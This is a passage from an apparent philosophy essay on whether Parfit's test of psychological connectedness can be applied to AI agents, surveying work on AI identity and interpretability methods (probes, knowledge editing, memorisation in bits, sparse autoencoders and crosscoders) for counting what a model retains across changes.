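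If we counted only notes, this move would not change the count. The billing agent would also keep its 150 connections if its developers replaced the weights, however different its behaviour became. A count should include patience only if the agent's behaviour shows it both before and after the change, because a note that describes an agent as patient is not itself a trait.

### What could replace a normal day

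We have been comparing the restarted agent with its own total on Monday, but Parfit's test needs a baseline, *N*. One option is the number of connections a human has over a normal day. Anna had 1,118 in the earlier example, so half is 559. If we leave out the weights, the agent has 150 connections and fails. If we include them, it has 100,150 and passes, but so does the unrelated copy.

A day is also an odd unit for a system that doesn't sleep or forget just because time passes. An agent might run twenty sessions in a morning and then go unused for a month. If nobody edits its files, it loses nothing during that month.

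If we instead based the standard on how many connections the system itself usually retains, it would be too easy to meet, as it is with people. The billing agent would pass, because 150 connections may be normal for it after a restart.

The standard would also change with each upgrade. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. If we treat these figures as the normal share of facts retained, half of that share would be about 34% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. A system that kept 40% would then meet the 2025 standard but not the 2026 one.

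A fixed number of tasks seems better. Researchers could give many agents the same ten tasks, restart them and ask each the same questions, then use the median number of correct answers as *N*. This would not depend on how much time had passed, and it would give every agent the same standard, as Parfit's wording requires. But *N* would depend on which tasks and agents the researchers chose. If more than half of the agents keep no files, and the questions cover only the tasks, *N* could be zero and every system would pass. Including only agents that keep files would avoid this, much as using only adults kept newborns out of the human baseline.

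### What recent writers propose

Counting psychological connections requires first deciding which things to compare. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count the models themselves, partly by analogy with software. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates for a mind: a model running in one conversation, the part of that conversation in which it has a single persona, and everything that produces the persona across all of a model's conversations. The third candidate can include two conversations that share no memories, and Beckmann and Butlin admit that this lack of psychological connection is a significant disadvantage.

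Hao and Ho (2026) showed in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that asking the system would not settle the matter. They trained versions of five models to identify "I" with one of five things: the weights, the running process, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short exchanges that stated what "I" was but expressed no desires or intentions.

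Before this training, the models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Afterwards the figure was 83% for versions trained to identify with their preferences, 70% for those trained to identify with their weights, and 0% for those trained to identify with the running process. The researchers also asked which three of five attributes a new deployment should keep. Versions trained to identify with their weights put the weights first 74 percentage points more often than the original models did. A model's answer about what it is therefore depends a good deal on its training, so it cannot be independent evidence for a counting rule.

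Hao and Ho also gave each version conditions for its survival, but these are all-or-nothing. For a model that identifies with its weights, changing the weights produces a different individual. Taken literally, this condition means that even a tiny change to one weight would be enough, so there are no degrees of connectedness to count.

Others say what should last but not how much of it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks future digital agents will need a memory that carries forward beliefs, intentions and dispositions, along with core characteristics that change slowly, if at all. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) recommends spreading an agent's identity over several stores, because an identity kept in a single store could be lost with it. Backup copies would protect the billing agent's 150 connections without adding any, since each connection counts once however many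 copies exist.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to divide AI systems, for legal purposes, into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and ask whether there is then one agent or eighteen. They propose a company that people own and AI systems run, so that a court knows whom to hold liable. This would help to count agents, but it does not measure how connected an agent is with itself at another time.

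Ru suggests that users' judgments draw on how an AI companion looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and its history with the user, but gives these factors no fixed weights.

Hendrycks's formula comes closest to a measure. It divides the credit for information among the systems that share it. Hendrycks uses it to distinguish updates that add new abilities while preserving an AI system's character and memories from updates that overwrite that character and those memories, which he regards as destroying the system and then replacing it. The formula would give the billing agent almost no credit for its weights and full credit for notes that no other system has. But he leaves open whether to include all information or only psychological contents, and many of the agent's notes may record only impersonal facts, such as where the company keeps its old invoices.

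## Looking for countable units inside a model

If mental contents come in natural units anywhere, they should be easiest to find in a language model. Developers can print every number inside a model, copy it, and ask each copy the same question from exactly the same starting state. Nobody can do this with Anna, and questioning her may give her new beliefs. Developers can restore a model to its earlier state after an interview, so that it keeps nothing from the questions.

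Researchers have measured what models contain by counting facts, bits, and features (directions in a model's internal activity that track recognisable content).

### Finding out whether a model knows a fact

Asking a model questions and marking its answers is the simplest way to count the facts it knows, but this can miss some, because a model can answer wrongly and still contain the information. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares external tests, which use only the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, with an internal test. For the internal test, the researchers recorded the numbers that the model computed while it processed a question together with a candidate answer, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from these numbers whether the answer was correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a probe ranks answers more accurately than any external test can,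 and they found strong evidence of it. A count of known facts would therefore be higher with the probe than without it.

Some of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may be accessible without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. In half the cases, one change of meaning had made the conclusion invalid. The paper examines how much of the gap between probes and answers requires internal access, and connects the gap with a known fault, a bias towards particular answer labels. If a model nearly always answers "yes" but gives "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion follows, adjusting for the bias could recover the knowledge from those probabilities.

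We could also test for use instead of recall. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), small, heavily compressed models still write rare words that they can no longer define. We would count such a word as kept if we tested usage, but as lost if we tested definitions.

### What changes along with one fact

Developers can also deliberately change a fact in a model. Some editing methods find and alter the parameters (the model's numerical weights) that seem to hold the fact. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that one such change should lead to others. They write each fact as a triplet, such as (Rome, country, Italy). If an edit replaces Italy with France, the model should also change its answers about which country the Colosseum is in and which language people speak in Rome. The ripple effect of an edit is the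 set of triplets that the model would have to add, change or delete, and the edit's severity is the number of triplets in that set.

Severity depends on which triplets are on the list, so it is not simply a count of the beliefs that depend on one fact. An edit that places Rome in France also makes it true that Rome and Lyon are in the same country, and false that Rome is outside France. Anna's endless beliefs about the planets show how long such a list could become. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses logical rules to work out which further facts to test, so its list depends on the rules it includes.

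Edited models often fail to make the further changes that an edit implies. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that parameter-editing methods average below 50% on tests of ripple effects. *SUIT* (2025) compared three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The methods scored between 19% and 26% on logical consequences, and zero on one of the two tests that required combining facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cautions about comparing such scores, because the benchmark scores each method only on the edits it made successfully. In that paper's tests, the number of successful edits ranged from 18 to 99.

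After a typical edit, a model may place Rome in France but the Colosseum in Italy. This is like Anna giving the new address of Ruth's office and then setting off for the old one. If ten questions on our list depend on where Rome is, a perfect edit would change all ten answers, but a clumsy one might change only three. The clumsy edit would then preserve seven more connections with the earlier model, although the developers set out to change the same single fact in both cases.

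Edits can also disturb facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls these changes negative ripples, as when changing a footballer's team also changes the model's answer about his nationality. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit to one fact is more likely to change a related fact if learning each would push the model's parameters in a similar direction. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicted these changes more accurately and used its own measure to map the links among 11,427 facts.

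These maps come close to applying the test of Gareth Evans, who suggested treating whatever someone learns and loses together as one unit. Researchers can run this experiment on a model. But the links come in degrees, so someone has to choose how strong a link must be before two facts count as one unit. The groups also seem to depend partly on the editing method. In the *SUIT* comparison, two methods scored 100% on preserving facts that should have stayed the same and the third scored 7%, though the scores may be based on different sets of successful edits.

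### How many bits a model stores

Researchers have also measured models' memory in bits, as Landauer did with people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts and found that the models could store two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

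Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences instead, so that the models could not do well by learning general patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities. Choosing among 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits, so a whole sequence takes 704. A model that has memorised some of the sequence can predict its tokens, which makes a shorter description possible:

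memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

If a sequence takes 704 bits to encode without the model and 104 with it, the model has memorised 600 bits of that sequence. The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset, then used larger datasets until the total stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on the model's capacity, because training does not always make the best use of the parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

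*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits for models that learned random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) had models memorise up to 49,920 made-up facts and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits for the larger datasets. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure falls to one bit when the model sees each fact 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

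The measure can be zero even when a model has learned something. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. It counted a training sequence only if the model could describe it in fewer than 704 bits. For one model, training reduced the number of bits needed to describe new random sequences from 1,068 to about 840, because the adapter had learned what random tokens are generally like. But with the largest dataset, no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the adapter's measured memory was zero.

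A more basic problem, which also applies to Landauer's estimate, is that we cannot work out how many separate things a model remembers from the number of bits it has memorised. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random sequences completely, or 704,000 bits, and keeps 60% of those bits (422,400) after further training. It may have kept 600 complete sequences, or 60% of every sequence. If only a complete sequence counts as a connection, it has 600 connections in the first case and none in the second.

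We could instead compare the bits directly and report 60% in both cases. This would give a definite answer, but to a different question.

Models can also use different numbers of bits to store the same facts. Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could answer every question in a dataset correctly. Smaller models were enough when the facts included symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling. A model that has learned that siblinghood is mutual can work out one fact in each pair from the other, so 100 facts about siblings contain only about as much information as 50 unrelated ones. The models showed this advantage only when the researchers searched widely for good training settings; with a narrower search, symmetric facts needed models as large as random facts did. Two models could therefore know the same 100 facts, one by storing each separately and the other by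 storing half of them and a rule.

### How researchers extract features

Features seem more promising because researchers look for them in the model's own activity. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. We can think of these as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, where moving in one direction might correspond to a text being more about chemistry. Models seem to represent many more things than they have coordinates, so a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions that each respond to only one thing.

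The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately. They first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. The SAE's encoder turns each recorded list into a longer list of numbers, its latents, nearly all of which are zero. Each latent has a direction of its own. The decoder multiplies each active latent's strength by its direction and adds the results together to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

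reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active latents

where *λ* sets how strongly to favour using few latents at once. (Some versions instead fix the number that can be active.) Finally, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and describe what they have in common.

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE will have before they train it. Someone who counts the latents to find out how many features the model has will therefore mostly get back the number the researchers chose.

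A larger SAE also divides the same content more finely. In one case, a small SAE had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in base64. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this kind of result with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty is lower with nine latents, although they add no information.

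Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting follows from the standard training objective. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for labradors. The labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is, and Dorrell proves that two such latents cannot both belong to an optimal solution unless they point in the same direction. Replacing the dog latent with one for each breed removes the overlap. With an unlimited number of latents, one optimal solution gives every recorded list of activations its own latent. The number of features could then grow with the amount of text researchers used, even if the model stayed the same.

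### Whether any features are basic

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. If an added latent helps the smaller SAE rebuild the activations more accurately, it contains something the smaller SAE had missed; if accuracy falls, it repeats something already there. A shortcut is to compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, a latent counted as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or less. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536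 latents in one SAE were missing from the SAE half its size, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

To test whether latents could be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large SAE. The second SAE described each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, combined latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given a description of such a combination, another language model picked the matching original latent out of five 73% of the time. The researchers concluded that no size of SAE gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the analysis shows that many latents can be divided but doesn't identify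 all their parts.

Even two SAEs of the same size can find different features in the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random seed, shared 30% of their features. An unchanged model could therefore seem to have lost 70% of its features. If the baseline *N* also came from separately trained SAEs, it would be equally low and the model would still pass Parfit's test, but the 30% would not measure how much the model had changed.

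Newer work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting numbers. On average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others, and most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the space in each SAE, just as two people can describe positions on the same floor with differently angled pairs of arrows. We could then compare regions across SAEs, but we could not work out how many separate contents a region holds by counting its features.

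The best case for basic units comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Peng and colleagues assume that a model builds all its activations from a fixed list of features, using only a few at a time, and that texts combine these features in enough different ways. Under some further technical conditions, they prove that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer features at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also prove that small sparse autoencoders should find some of the most common features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

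The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Some features that had split came back in larger SAEs. For example, a latent for words beginning with "a" became harder to find in medium-sized SAEs and reappeared in the largest. This no longer happened when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once, so at least some splitting comes from too strict a limit on active latents.

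This weakens the case against basic units, since Leask and colleagues may have seen features in the middle of splitting, but it does not yet settle the matter. Peng and colleagues have not tested the activations inside a chatbot, and their proofs assume that a fixed list of features exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether real SAEs meet the conditions for a unique answer. Even if the theory is right, nobody knows how long the full list is, so we might be able to compare a model's most common features at two times, but not all its features.

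### Comparing two models by their features

To compare a model with its successor, researchers can use a crosscoder, an SAE that they train on two models at once. Each latent has a single strength for a given text but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the original version of Gemma 2 2B with a version that its developers had trained further for conversation. If *b* is the length of a latent's direction in the original model and *c* its length in the chat model, its score is

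½ × (1 + (*c* − *b*) / max(*c*, *b*))

A latent that only the chat model uses scores 1, one that only the original uses scores 0, and one that both use equally scores 0.5. The researchers classed latents scoring above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as original-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A latent with a *c* of 10 and a *b* of 5 scores 0.75, so it falls into none of these groups.

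The standard crosscoder could show differences between the models that did not exist. Its training penalises long directions, so it may shrink a direction to zero even though the original model still uses that content a little. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same content in the original model from a combination of other latents. A test of how well each supposedly chat-only latent explained the original model's activations showed that most of the 3,176 were not specific to the chat model. A different kind of crosscoder, which keeps only the most active latents instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only latents included some for false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and reasons to refuse a request.

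When the two models are less alike, the method can instead find too many shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes this bias in the standard method, and a version that tries to offset it by reserving a tenth of the latents for features found in only one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token with one that uses them all. It found no clear division between shared and unshared features, and some of those in between pointed in nearly opposite directions in the two models. So a count of shared features might make a chat model look too different from the version it came from, and an unrelated model look too similar.

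Even an accurate list of features would leave out changes that matter to connectedness. Minder and colleagues note that their method cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Suppose two versions of a model share a feature for refusing requests, but the older version refused to help with weapons and the newer one refuses to discuss politics. The trait has changed even though the feature has lasted. Similarly, two models that share a feature for Einstein can both represent him but may believe different things about him.

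### Repeatable counts and privileged counts

Researchers can repeat many of these counts exactly on a model. If they fix the parameters, the questions and their wording, and always take the most probable answer, they will get the same number of correct answers each time. They can also recalculate how many bits a model has memorised from a dataset. To repeat a count of features, they need to keep the same trained SAE or crosscoder and the same cut-off for a match, because retraining with a different random seed would give a different list of features.

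A repeatable count would also be privileged if something in the model gave us reason to use its units rather than others. No fact about a model determines which questions to put on the list. Bits are the same for every model, but they do not mark where one content ends and another begins. Features are better candidates, because some of them recur across SAEs of different sizes and account for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations. Such evidence can also rule out bad methods, as it did when Minder and colleagues found that a method had produced false differences between the two versions of Gemma.

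Peng and colleagues matched features in two ways, by how similar their directions were and by how similarly they responded to texts, with a cut-off of 0.7 for both. For one of their models, 72.6% of the features in the SAE with 4,096 latents persisted by the first measure and 59.7% by the second, or about 2,970 and 2,450 features. Both counts come from the same SAEs and the same unchanged model. Anyone with those SAEs can reproduce both, but nothing researchers have found in the model makes either count the correct one.
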